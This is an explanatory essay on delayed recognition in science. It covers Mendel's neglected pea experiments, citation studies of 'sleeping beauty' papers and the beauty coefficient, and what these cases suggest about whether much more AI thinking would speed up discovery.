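# Delayed recognition in science and whether more thinking speeds discovery

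## What a late discovery can and cannot show

Delayed recognition occurs when a published result gets little use for years and then becomes important. The standard example is Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance in peas, which biologists largely ignored from 1866 to 1900. Other discoveries come late because no one has the idea until decades after the necessary materials and knowledge are available. Historians, sociologists and economists have long studied such cases for their own sake. The cases are now also relevant to forecasting whether discovery would speed up in proportion if AI supplied vastly more thinking, or whether something else would determine the pace.

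Some forecasters cite late discoveries as evidence that thinking is scarce. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, pointed to the gene-editing tool CRISPR and messenger RNA vaccines as advances that came, or won support, years later than they might have. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones treats more formally the question of whether more thinking speeds discovery. His answer depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks delay the rest.

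Forecasters have large increases in thinking in mind. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. Even with 900 times as much thinking, the interviewers concluded, computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Past experience also gives some reason to doubt that discovery speeds up in proportion to thinking. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the American economic think tank EIG, notes that the number of researchers has risen greatly in recent decades while productivity growth has been historically weak. That comparison is crude because it doesn't distinguish a shortage of equipment from good ideas becoming harder to find.

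### Three waits

A late discovery may have been waiting for any of three things, and more thinking helps with each to a different degree.

The wait for the idea is the time between a discovery becoming possible and someone thinking of it. The stethoscope is a good candidate for a long wait of this kind. René Laennec made the first one in 1816 from a rolled-up sheet of paper, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), puts it among the inventions that came very late. More thinking shortens this wait directly, because each additional person thinking about a problem is another chance for someone to have the idea.

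The wait for notice is the time between a result's publication and its serious use by others. A small example comes from the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, set an AI system to work on 700 of them that an online catalogue marked as open. The system solved number 1089, and human checkers then found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered it. The 1981 paper's authors seem not to have realised that they had settled a problem of Erdős's. More thinking can shorten a wait like this through reading alone.

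Some discoveries must wait until the necessary instruments, materials, data, computing power or experiments are available. People drew flying machines for centuries, but powered flight needed an engine that was powerful enough for its weight, and Tabarrok dates such engines to about 1880. Thinking can shorten this wait only indirectly, by improving instruments and experiments. A well-designed experiment may settle in one run what a poor one leaves open after five. But "cells and animals run at a fixed speed", as Amodei writes, and many experiments must be done in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. He adds that particle physicists already have plenty of theories and lack the data to choose between them. Over longer periods, he expects intelligence to find ways round these limits, for example with laboratory methods that replace work on live animals.

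Tabarrok's categories of ideas fit this scheme fairly well. Ideas ahead of their time, such as Charles Babbage's mechanical computer or Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, had to wait until the means to build them existed. Ideas of their time, such as calculus and the telephone, were "in the air", and several people often reached them at once. Ideas behind their time could have come much earlier; his examples include randomised clinical trials and experimental economics. These categories have no obvious place for a neglected paper, whose author had the idea in good time but lacked readers.

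### Forty years, divided up

In an invented case, a discovery arrives 40 years after it became possible. Nobody had the idea for the first 20 years, nobody noticed the paper for the next 15, and experiments took the last 5. The example assumes that applying ten times as much thinking to any of these waits cuts it to a tenth.

| Where the extra thinking goes | Idea | Notice | Experiments | Total years | Speed-up |
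|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Having ideas | 2 | 15 | 5 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Having ideas and reading papers | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| The same, plus designs that halve the experiments | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited thinking, experiments unchanged | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Even unlimited thinking would make this discovery at most eight times faster, so ten times the thinking cannot make it ten times faster. The split between stages matters more than the total. If the idea had taken 5 years, getting noticed 5 and experiments 30, ten times the thinking applied to ideas and reading would have cut the 40 years to 31, a speed-up of 1.3 times. Someone who knows only that the discovery came 40 years late cannot tell which of these two histories occurred.

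The assumption that ten times the thinking cuts the wait for an idea to a tenth is generous. It roughly holds if the new minds search independently. Suppose that in each year before a discovery is made, there is a 5% chance that someone makes it. The average wait is then 20 years. With ten times as many independent searchers, the yearly chance rises to about 40% and the average wait falls to two and a half years. Thousands of copies of one AI model might well share the same blind spots, and would then add much less. In fields where ideas already wait for equipment, faster thinking mostly lengthens the queue unless it also increases the number of informative experiments the field can run in a given time.

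Real delays are also harder than invented ones to divide into waiting for notice and waiting for other findings. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues showed that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), recalled that geneticists discussed the result widely but could do little with it for eight years. Only one of 20 eminent essayists at a 1950 symposium on the history of genetics gave it more than a passing mention. The result had readers despite this apparent neglect, but most of them believed that DNA was a monotonous chain repeating the same four units, which could hardly carry a message. Erwin Chargaff's measurements of DNA's composition, and then a 1952 experiment with viruses by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase, made the conclusion usable.

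Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps could connect it to the accepted knowledge of its day. If he was right that Avery's discovery was premature, having more people read the paper more carefully would have helped little. Working out which experiment to do next would have helped more, but someone would still have had to do the experiment.

### Who is missing from the record

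Collections of neglected discoveries contain only the neglected ideas that somebody later revived. Stent gave an example from his own time of an idea they leave out. In the 1960s experimental psychologists reported that they could transfer a learned task to an untrained animal by injecting or feeding it an extract of a trained animal's tissue. Other scientists had trouble repeating the experiments, and few neurophysiologists tried to check them. The claim never became accepted biology, so nobody cites it as a neglected discovery.

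For every neglected discovery like Mendel's, there may be a great many claims of this kind, and ignoring them saves work. During the First World War, chemists rejected Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, and they rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Yet Stent quotes Polanyi as saying that scientists must disregard evidence against the accepted view in the hope that it will prove false or irrelevant. To learn how much harm neglect does, one would have to take all the papers that scientists ignored in some year and count how many deserved better. The answer matters for AI because an AI reading neglected papers would have to sort the good from the bad. Checking a paper may take little work if it only means following a proof, but checking the memory claim meant training and injecting animals.

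The record also leaves out discoveries that nobody has made yet, which biases it in the other direction. Suppose 100 discoveries all became possible 50 years ago, and each had a 2% chance of being made in any given year. By now people would have made about 64 of them, after an average wait of about 21 years. The true average wait is 50 years, but the record doesn't yet include the 36 discoveries with the longest waits. Anyone who studies only completed discoveries will therefore tend to underestimate how long ideas take to arrive once they are possible.

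Hindsight distorts the judgement of single cases. The legal scholar Gregory Mandel asked mock jurors whether an inventor's solution would have been obvious beforehand, but told only some of them what it was. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reports that knowing the solution made it look more obvious, that this effect was larger than in earlier studies of other legal judgements, and that explicitly warning jurors against hindsight did not help. According to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), jurors who knew the invention and called it obvious were also more confident than those who had judged without knowing it. A historian who asks when people could first have thought of the stethoscope also knows the answer already. The likely error is to set the date too early, which makes the wait for the idea look longer than it was.

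### When to call an invention late

It is also hard to date when an invention became "possible" because a device may be buildable long before it is useful. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, collected many claims that an invention could have come earlier and then proposed standards of evidence for them in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* (2020). He first asks for precision about which invention is meant. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven spinning ball in the first century, and some people conclude that Rome could have had steam power. But James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque, by one analysis that Crawford cites. Crawford considers a device that is too weak, costly or unreliable for real work a demonstration, and he would measure the delay only from when a practical version became feasible.

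Anyone who claims that an invention could have come much earlier must show that every part, material and manufacturing process it needed was already available. Crawford himself failed to do this for the first forerunner of the bicycle. He had described it as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies, until a reader pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings. Naval flag signals, which came into use only in the late 1700s, puzzled him for longer. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (2022), he accepts the explanation that sailors first needed telescopes on board to make out distant flags.

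Crawford's model case for the opposite claim, that an invention could not have come sooner, is the electronic computer. People had a strong motive to build one, several earlier machines had worked, and vacuum tubes made a measurable difference. ENIAC, finished in 1945, used them to multiply over 2,000 times faster than a leading machine built on magnetic relays. Crawford concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907. He leaves open whether the next 38 years of delay happened because the tubes were not yet reliable enough or because only an insight was lacking. So even in his best-documented case, it is unclear how much of the delay came from a missing idea and how much from missing technology.

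Crawford also considers it normal for a decade or more to pass between a key technology and a commercial product, or two to three decades when the starting point is a scientific discovery. A gap is more telling when the invention had an obvious benefit to a major industry, as the cotton gin did, than when it was a wheeled suitcase. By 2022 he could not immediately name a gap that his model failed to explain. This is weak evidence for the model, because it is flexible enough to allow for market size, the speed of communication, social taboos and the total amount of research effort. If a lack of research effort explains a gap, then too few people were working on the problem, and AI might relieve that shortage. More thinking could therefore have shortened even some delays that were normal.

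### Sleeping papers and simultaneous discoveries

Researchers who study citations call papers sleeping beauties if they get few citations for a long time and then a sharp rise. They rank these papers by a score called the beauty coefficient. Sleeping beauties suggest that scientific attention is very scarce. Multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently find the same thing, seems to suggest the opposite. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection. If several people have the same idea at the same time, there seem to be enough people thinking already.

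Simultaneous discovery and delayed recognition can both occur because they usually concern different ideas. When everyone can see that an answer would be important, many people look for it, and some find it independently. When the importance becomes clear only afterwards, few people look, and few read the paper if someone writes it. The economist Matt Clancy gives rough estimates in *How common is independent discovery?* If an ordinary idea has a 2 to 3% chance of being discovered each year, there is a better than even chance that nobody finds it within 20 years. At 10% a year, a plausible figure for an important idea, that chance falls to 12%. Lists of simultaneous discoveries exaggerate how common they are, because their compilers draw on famous cases. A discovery can also belong to both groups. Mendel's results were largely overlooked until several botanists arrived at them independently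 around 1900.

How much extra thinking achieves therefore depends on which questions it is applied to. If an idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, ten times as many independent searchers would cut the average wait from ten years to about a year and a half. For an overlooked idea with a 2% chance, the same increase would cut the wait from 50 years to between five and six. But this would require AI researchers to take up questions that look unpromising. If they work only on problems that human scientists already consider important, the average wait for the overlooked idea will still be 50 years.

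## Papers that went uncited for decades

Citation databases record which papers cite which, and when, so researchers can use them to measure how long millions of papers went unnoticed. They also include papers that nobody ever revived, which collections of famous cases leave out. The databases show when a paper gained attention but not why it took so long, because the citation record looks the same whether readers missed a useful result or had no use for it yet.

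### From case histories to counts

Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, began writing about neglected papers in 1970 with a note on Mendel. He invited readers of his magazine to send in examples and checked them against the index. *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Garfield, 1990) presented six possible cases, two from readers and four from the index. By then he counted a paper as a case of delayed recognition if it had ten citations or fewer at age ten and ten times as many by age 20.

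Garfield's own 1980 essay on delayed recognition was also slow to gain citations. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) found that other people cited the essay only ten times in 25 years, and that Garfield supplied 16 of its first 21 citations. It then gained 20 citations in the four years from 2007. Mir and Ausloos call this a feeble awakening, where "awakening" is the field's word for the start of a rise in citations.

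In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) examined about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that scientists cite nearly all significant research soon after it appears. In *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*, Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018) reported that only 1.3 papers in 10,000 had little impact at first and many citations later, which is roughly 60 of the scientific papers published in a year.

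In the same year, Anthony van Raan of Leiden University coined the name "sleeping beauty" for these papers. He described each one by the depth of its sleep (citations per year while neglected), the length of the sleep, and the intensity of the awakening (citations per year over the next four years). In his fitted formula, the number of sleeping beauties falls with the 2.7th power of the length and the 6.6th power of the intensity, so doubling the length cuts the number about 6.5-fold and doubling the intensity cuts it nearly 100-fold.

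The number of sleeping beauties depends heavily on the cut-offs used to define them. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) examined about a million physics papers that averaged at most one citation a year for their first ten years. Over the next ten years, 389 of them averaged at least 5 citations a year, 41 averaged at least 10, 7 averaged at least 20, and none averaged 50.

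### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the cut-offs with a single score, the beauty coefficient or B. To calculate it, one plots a paper's citations year by year and draws a straight line from the year of publication to the year of the peak. For each year one takes the shortfall of the actual citations below the line, divides it by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), and adds up the results:

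$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{p} \frac{L(t) - c(t)}{\max(1,\,c(t))}, \qquad L(t) = c(0) + \frac{t}{p}\,\bigl(c(p) - c(0)\bigr)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the number of citations the paper receives at age $t$, $p$ is the age at which yearly citations peak, and $L(t)$ is the height of the straight line at age $t$.

If a paper gets no citations for 20 years and then 40 in year 20, the line rises by two citations a year, so the shortfalls are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 38 in year 19. They add up to a score of 380, above the 317.93 needed to rank among the study's 1,000 highest scorers. The awakening is the point on the citation curve farthest from the line, which here is year 19.

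Dividing by each year's citations makes the score sensitive to small numbers. The same paper would score 361 if it had received one citation a year from year 1 to year 19, 171 with two a year, and 57 with five. A few citations every year can therefore keep a paper out of the top of the ranking.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers published over more than a century, each cited at least once. The cutoff is about 33 for the top 1%, about 90 for the top 0.1% and about 318 for the top 1,000, and the highest score is 11,600. The researchers found no break in the scores between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. This conflicts with Glänzel and Garfield less than it seems to, because Ke and colleagues also count the many milder delays. Extreme delays are rare in both studies. The top 1,000 make up 0.45 papers in 10,000,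 compared with 1.3 in the older estimate.

### How much chance and growth explain

Some papers would be cited late even if the delay had no interesting cause. Ke and colleagues tested two simple explanations of this kind on about 385,000 physics papers. In one test, they swapped citations between papers at random, keeping each paper's total and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest delayed-recognition score was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data. In the other, they reassigned each new paper's references so that papers with more citations were more likely to gain another. This also produced a much smaller range of scores, with a clear ceiling.

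So neither the random timing of citations nor the tendency of cited papers to attract more citations can explain the extreme cases in physics. Fashion is harder to rule out. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists pick papers at random and copy references from them. One simulated paper was barely cited for ten years and then became widely cited. *Theory of citing* (2011) points out that, in this model, one paper can become widely cited while another of equal merit is ignored. However, the papers at the top of the ranking were neglected for far longer than ten years.

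In *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021) built a model in which scientists could recognise each paper's eventual importance as soon as it appeared. The model reproduced the delayed-recognition scores of most papers in a database of about 60 million, but the real data contained more extreme scores. Mild delays may therefore need no explanation beyond chance, though the longest ones probably do.

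The growth of science can also give a paper a high beauty coefficient (B) even if it was never neglected. Van Raan and Winnink (2017), in *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?*, measured growth of about 4% a year in the physics, chemistry and engineering literature. If a paper started with one citation a year and kept a constant share of a literature growing at that rate, it would get about 50 citations a year after a century. Its B would be about 215, well inside the top 1%.

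Miura and colleagues found that the average old paper does not gain citations as the literature grows. Growth could still inflate the score of a standard method that stays in use. Bornmann and colleagues corrected for growth by dividing each paper's yearly citations by the average for its field in that year. They still found a late rise in 315 of 5.4 million papers from 1980 to 1990, or about 0.6 in 10,000.

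### What the top 15 were waiting for

The highest-scoring papers are mostly from physics and chemistry, and citations to most of them rose around 2000. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) discusses four of them, by Herbert Freundlich; William Hummers and Richard Offeman; Karl Pearson; and Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. For the other eleven, the subject and the date when citations rose suggest an explanation but do not prove it.

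| Paper | Published | Awoke | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | New water purification methods |
| Hummers and Offeman, graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | Graphene |
| Patterson, particle size from X-rays | 1939 | 2004 | Probably nanoparticle research |
| Cassie and Baxter, wetting of porous surfaces | 1944 | 2002 | Probably engineered water-repellent surfaces |
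| Turkevich and colleagues, colloidal gold | 1951 | 1997 | Probably nanoparticle research |
| Pearson, lines and planes of closest fit | 1901 | 2002 | Citing habits and larger datasets |
| Stoney, tension in metal films | 1909 | 1989 | Probably thin films in electronics |
| Pickering, emulsions | 1907 | 1998 | Perhaps new materials made from emulsions |
| Wenzel, resistance of surfaces to wetting | 1936 | 2003 | Probably engineered water-repellent surfaces |
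| Wilson, probable inference | 1927 | 1999 | Perhaps only notice |
| Langmuir, constitution of solids and liquids | 1916 | 2003 | Unclear; Langmuir was already famous |
| Møller and Plesset, many-electron systems | 1934 | 1982 | Probably computing power |
| Pugh, elasticity and plasticity of metals | 1954 | 2005 | Unclear |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | Bell's argument, then laser experiments |
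| Washburn, capillary flow | 1921 | 1995 | Unclear |

In 1958, Hummers and Offeman published a recipe for graphitic oxide, which chemists now use as a starting point for making graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A careful reader in 1970 would have found the method sound but had little reason to use it. Physicists isolated graphene in 2004, and citations to the paper began to rise sharply in 2007. People who needed the recipe to make graphene therefore overlooked it for at most about three of the intervening 49 years.

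The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen had readers from the start. It questioned whether quantum mechanics fully describes reality, given that measuring one particle seems to affect a distant partner instantly. The paper made a New York Times headline, and Einstein and Niels Bohr argued over it for the rest of their lives, but physicists had no way to settle the argument. In 1964 John Bell worked out what experiments should find if hidden properties of the particles explained the effect. John Clauser and colleagues put this into a more testable form in 1969, and advances in lasers made far more conclusive tests possible in the early 1980s. Because Bell's step was mathematical, the first 29 years of the delay seem at least partly due to a missing idea, while much of the rest was due to inadequate equipment.

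Pearson's case is different because scientists used his method all along. His 1901 paper described what became principal component analysis, which summarises a large table of data in a few variables. According to Works in Progress, researchers in fields from psychology to palaeontology used the technique long before the paper's citations rose, and every basic statistics course taught it. The rise around 2002 may have begun when one study happened to cite the original and others copied the reference. Ronald Fisher's exact test, published in 1922, and a 1949 paper on the Monte Carlo method also have high scores for delayed recognition despite decades of routine use. Citing the inventor of a famous method is an optional courtesy, so a change in citation habits looks like a rediscovery.

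Journal citation counts can also miss use outside academic journals. Van Raan and Winnink describe a 1991 paper on a new switching chip that no other researchers cited in its first five years, though a patent cited it after two. Of 282 papers that went largely uncited for ten years, 44 were cited in patents, on average about eight and a half years after publication. In recent years, the first patent citation has tended to come before scientists began citing the paper more often, so engineers may have found some of these papers while scientists appeared to be ignoring them.

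Of the top 15 papers, Edwin Wilson's is the best candidate for one that was overlooked while it would have been useful. It gave a better way to calculate the margin of error on a proportion, such as the share of patients who recover, than the approximation statisticians commonly used. They could have adopted it in 1927. Even in this case, neglect may not fully explain the delay, since Wilson's formula takes more arithmetic than the usual one, which mattered more before computers.

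Other evidence also suggests that some papers were rarely cited because their uses did not yet exist. Five of the nine highest-scoring papers in the physics data concern double exchange, a magnetic mechanism in certain manganese compounds. They came out between 1951 and 1960, and all five awoke in 1994. Readers are unlikely to have rediscovered each one separately in the same year. COVID-19 is the category with the most sleeping beauties in the data that Miura and colleagues studied. One of these papers, on the effects of the SARS virus in the brains of mice, had 26 citations by 2019 and 306 soon after the pandemic began.

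Van Raan gave a short explanation for each of the ten most cited papers among his recent physics cases. For seven, he named a later development, such as quantum computers, graphene or stronger evidence for dark matter. These explanations are his judgements, and he planned to check them by interviewing the scientists who first cited the papers. One of the seven, John McDonald's 1994 paper on dark matter particles, was also slow to be noticed. A 2001 paper cited it, but researchers who cited the 2001 paper took several more years to start citing McDonald's too. In 2007 he reposted the paper online with a note pointing out its relevance.

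McDonald's case is a reason not to generalise too far from the top 15. The score is highest for papers that received few citations for a very long time and then a great many, and heavy citation is easiest to achieve in large modern fields such as nanotechnology. Papers that were simply overlooked for five or ten years would rank much lower, and nobody has examined them one by one.

### Did other fields fail to look?

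Ke and colleagues found that for about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least 75% of the citations came from journals in other subject categories. One appealing explanation is that one field had an answer another field needed, and wider reading would have connected them. Consistent with this, a 2022 study by the data scientist Raul Rodriguez-Esteban, described in Works in Progress, found that biomedical scientists tend to combine findings from nearby subfields and leave most other combinations untried.

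But the 80% figure shows only where the citations eventually came from. It would be just as high if the second field did not exist when the paper came out. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of friendships in a small group that was splitting in two. It went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted his data, after a 2002 paper by Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman, as a standard test for methods of finding communities in networks. The data could not have been used this way before such methods existed. The subject categories are also narrow, so a citation between applied physics and condensed matter physics, for example, counts as coming from a different field.

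Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a missing connection or a missing tool delayed a discovery. Osamu Shimomura's team first reported the green fluorescent protein, which makes a jellyfish glow, in 1962. He later said he had not known of any use for it. After researchers cloned its gene in 1992, the biologist Martin Chalfie put the gene into bacteria and worms, where the protein lit up processes inside living cells. Chalfie, who came from another field, saw the use, but he could not have tried it without the cloned gene.

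Van Raan classed 53% of the sleeping beauties in physics and about 70% of those in chemistry as application-oriented, along with all those in engineering and computer science by definition. These shares do not by themselves show a missed connection between science and industry, because he did not give the equivalent shares for ordinary papers. His breakdown by field suggests that applied physics papers are not especially prone to neglect. They make up 13.7% of the physics sleeping beauties and 17.2% of all physics papers, while mathematical physics papers make up 7.0% and 1.3%. He does show that the applied sleeping beauties were isolated. Theoretical ones often shared references with one another, but applied ones rarely did, so a reader following citations would have had trouble finding the applied papers.

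Miura and colleagues tested the idea of missing connections more directly. For each of 36,847 sleeping beauties, they looked for its "prince", the paper that drew attention to it. They chose the paper most often cited alongside the sleeping one, provided that it appeared within five years of the awakening. They then sorted papers into fields according to which papers cited which, using only citations made up to that year. The prince came from a different field in 29% of cases, while 38% of random citations from the same years crossed fields. Awakenings were therefore more likely than ordinary citations to come from within the same field.

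This is limited evidence against missing connections as the main cause. The method found the right prince, the paper that started the rise in citations, in only four of ten cases that earlier researchers had identified. It also covers milder cases than the top 1,000 and includes only citations from the prince, while Ke and colleagues counted all citations. Citations could rise first in a paper's own field and later in others. Some awakenings did bring fields together. Of the pairs, 15% joined fields that were separate at the time and had merged by 2020, compared with 9% of random citations.

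The spread of online search is a rough test of what easier reading can do. Van Raan and Winnink found that the share of papers in physics, chemistry and engineering that became sleeping beauties stopped rising around 1998 and then stayed fairly constant. They suggest that the rise stopped because papers became easier to access. In medicine, van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of 'Sleeping Beauty' publications in medical research*, found that papers with a five-year sleep made up about the same share of all papers in 2007 as they had 20 years earlier. Search engines mainly help people who already know what to look for, so these findings are weaker evidence about a reader, human or machine, who could go through everything.

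Such a reader would still have to decide which papers to take seriously. The same medical data contain more than four million papers that had few citations in their first five years and never met the criteria for an awakening. About 5,200 papers met them, roughly one for every 800 that did not. Bornmann and colleagues compared delayed papers with others on features such as length and number of authors, and concluded that delayed recognition is probably unpredictable. Miura and colleagues also could not predict it from how unusual a citation between two fields was. Neither group judged the contents of the papers, which an expert reader would look at first.

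### Papers that open gaps

Recent work suggests that ideas that open a "knowledge gap" are especially likely to be recognized late. In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025) mapped the concepts in 34 million papers from 1900 to 2020, linking two concepts when a paper first combined them. Occasionally a new link joins the two ends of a chain of concepts and closes it into a ring. Kedrick and colleagues treat the empty space inside the ring, which no direct links cross, as a knowledge gap. Leonard Adleman closed such a ring in 1994, when he used DNA molecules to solve a small route-finding puzzle. Earlier research had connected DNA computing with such puzzles only indirectly, through image processing and the theory of logic circuits.

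Only 0.84% of papers open a gap of this kind. After adjustment for field, year, team size and number of references, they get 6.1% fewer citations in their first five years than papers that make no new combination of concepts, but 31.4% more over 20 years. They move ahead after about eight years. Papers that make a new combination without opening a gap follow a weaker version of the same pattern, with 1.9% fewer citations at first and 6.0% more later.

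These are averages, and the delay is much shorter than the decades-long delays at the top of Ke and colleagues' ranking. Some gap-opening papers had no delay. Sumio Iijima's 1991 report on carbon nanotubes, for example, collected 602 citations in five years. Kedrick and colleagues confirmed in five other databases that gap-opening papers have more impact, but their evidence on delay comes from one database.

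One study suggests that scientists need time both to notice a new area and to develop the tools to explore it, but its data do not separate the two. Its example of a delayed paper is the 1991 report in *Science* of optical coherence tomography, which uses light to make cross-sectional images of tissue such as the retina. The method took more than a decade to become standard in eye care. Because *Science* is one of the most widely read journals, a lack of readers is unlikely to have been the main reason for the delay.

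## Mendel's work on peas, 1866 to 1900

Historians studying Gregor Mendel's paper have letters, newspaper reports and the recollections of people involved, as well as citations. Müller-Wille (2018), in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity*, considers the paper almost certainly the most heavily studied text in the history of biology after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Mendel, a monk and teacher in Brünn (now Brno in the Czech Republic), spent eight years on the experiments.

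### One cross, counted

Mendel tested 34 pea varieties for two years, kept 22 that bred true, and followed seven traits that each came in two distinct forms. In one experiment he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, and all the hybrid seeds were round. He grew 253 plants from them, let them self-fertilise, and counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. The other six traits gave ratios between 2.82 and 3.16 to 1. Mendel called the form that appeared in the hybrids dominant, and the form that disappeared in them but reappeared in the next generation recessive. These figures come from Abbott and Fairbanks's translation, *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel* (2016).

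He then grew 565 plants from the round seeds. Of these, 193 produced only round seeds, while 372 again produced both kinds in a ratio of three to one. So a quarter of the original seeds were pure round, half were hybrid and a quarter were wrinkled. Mendel's explanation was that each egg or pollen cell of a hybrid carries only one of the two forms, that both sorts of cell are equally common, and that they combine at random. In modern notation, with R for round and r for wrinkled:

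$$\left(\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 r\right)^2 = \tfrac14 RR + \tfrac12 Rr + \tfrac14 rr$$

Mendel tested this by crossing plants that were hybrid for both seed shape and seed colour with plants that had wrinkled green seeds. If he was right, the cross would produce four kinds of seed in equal numbers. He got 31, 26, 27 and 26.

Historians disagree about how close Mendel came to the idea of a gene. In *Mendel, Mendelism and Genetics*, Olby (1997) notes that Mendel wrote the pure types as A and a, where a geneticist would write AA and aa, and doubts that Mendel thought in terms of paired hereditary particles. Olby still considers him the founder of genetics because he organised his crosses around pairs of traits and recognised simple ratios in the counts.

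### Who read the paper

Mendel presented the work at two meetings of Brünn's natural science society in early 1865, and a local newspaper singled out his numerical comparisons as noteworthy. Brannigan's *The Reification of Mendel* (1979) reports that the society mailed the 1866 volume containing his paper to 138 addresses, including the Royal Society and the Linnean Society in London. Brannigan lists eight works that cited the paper before 1900. Three of them, including an article in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, copied the reference from Wilhelm Focke's 1881 book on plant hybrids. The paper's known readers interpreted it in very different ways.

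| Reader | When | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Nägeli, botanist in Munich | 1866–73 | Exchanged letters with Mendel for seven years, but never took up the ratios |
| Hermann Hoffmann | 1869 | Reported that hybrids tend to revert to their parent species |
| Albert Blomberg | 1872 | Discussed the pea experiments in a dissertation and compared them with Charles Naudin's |
| Ivan Schmalhausen | 1874 | Apparently understood both the ratios and the explanation; mentioned them in an appendix to his thesis |
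| Wilhelm Focke | 1881 | Cited the work 15 times; wrote that Mendel "believed" he had found constant proportions |
| Carl Correns | 1896 | Read it and seems to have forgotten it |

Nägeli was probably the best qualified of them. He believed that parental traits blend in the offspring, and he worked on hawkweeds, which often set seed without fertilisation and so don't follow the pea pattern. Mendel tried hawkweeds too, and his results appeared to contradict his findings in peas. According to *The power of stories in Pediatrics and Genetics*, Mendel also sent Nägeli pea seeds with instructions, but Nägeli did not confirm the experiments. Nägeli published his own theory of heredity in 1884, the year Mendel died, and seemed by then to have forgotten their correspondence.

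### The spring of 1900

Hugo de Vries, a Dutch botanist, spent the 1890s crossing more than 30 species to find out how new species arise. In March 1900 he submitted a German paper on the separation of traits in hybrids. In it he credited Mendel and said he had learned of Mendel's work only after finishing most of his own experiments. He also published a short French note that did not mention Mendel. Correns received the French note on 21 April and had his own paper ready by the next evening. He named the result "Mendel's law", which made clear that neither he nor de Vries had been first. Erich von Tschermak, an Austrian, submitted his paper in June.

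Olby thinks textbooks are too generous in crediting de Vries, Tschermak and Correns with three independent rediscoveries of Mendel's work. In 1899 de Vries published a count of 3,167 yellow and 1,092 white maize seeds, a ratio of 2.90 to 1, and remarked only that the hybrids could reproduce the types of their two parents. Olby concludes that de Vries reorganised his data into Mendelian ratios only after reading Mendel. Tschermak saw the three-to-one ratio in his own counts but did not arrive at Mendel's theory independently. Correns said that he had found both the ratio and the explanation himself, but he had read Mendel's paper four years earlier.

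### Why so few took it up

The oldest explanation is that Mendel and the journal he published in were obscure. He did little to promote himself, and Brannigan finds no sign that he sent the paper to Darwin or Darwin's allies. But Nägeli had the paper, and anyone working on plant hybrids after 1881 could find it in Focke. *Delayed Recognition* (Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, 2021) still lists the author's position in the scientific hierarchy among the proposed causes of late recognition. The sociologist Stephen Cole tested this idea on physicists in 1970, using citations to their papers, and concluded that the content of the work mattered more than the author's standing. But Cole also judged quality by citations, so he would have counted a good paper that nobody picked up as a poor one, which limits how well his test applies to Mendel.

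Another sociologist, Bernard Barber, argued in *Science* in 1961 that scientists themselves resist discoveries. In a subtitle that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg quotes in *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004), Barber complained that this resistance had received less scrutiny than the religious and ideological kinds. Nägeli is an example, since Mendel's results conflicted with Nägeli's belief in blending. The secretary of the Brünn society also recalled in 1902 that people had known the work but ignored it because Darwin's views were dominant. But scientists who resist a discovery usually raise objections, and there is little sign of any in print. Hoffmann and Focke reported Mendel's results calmly, as further examples of what they already knew.

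Stent thought Mendel's discovery was neglected because it was premature, not because it was obscure. In the 1860s, he argued, nobody could connect separate hereditary units with what was known of anatomy and physiology, and Mendel's statistics were foreign to biologists. By 1900 statistics had become common in biology, and microscopists had described chromosomes and how they divide, so visible structures could explain Mendel's results.

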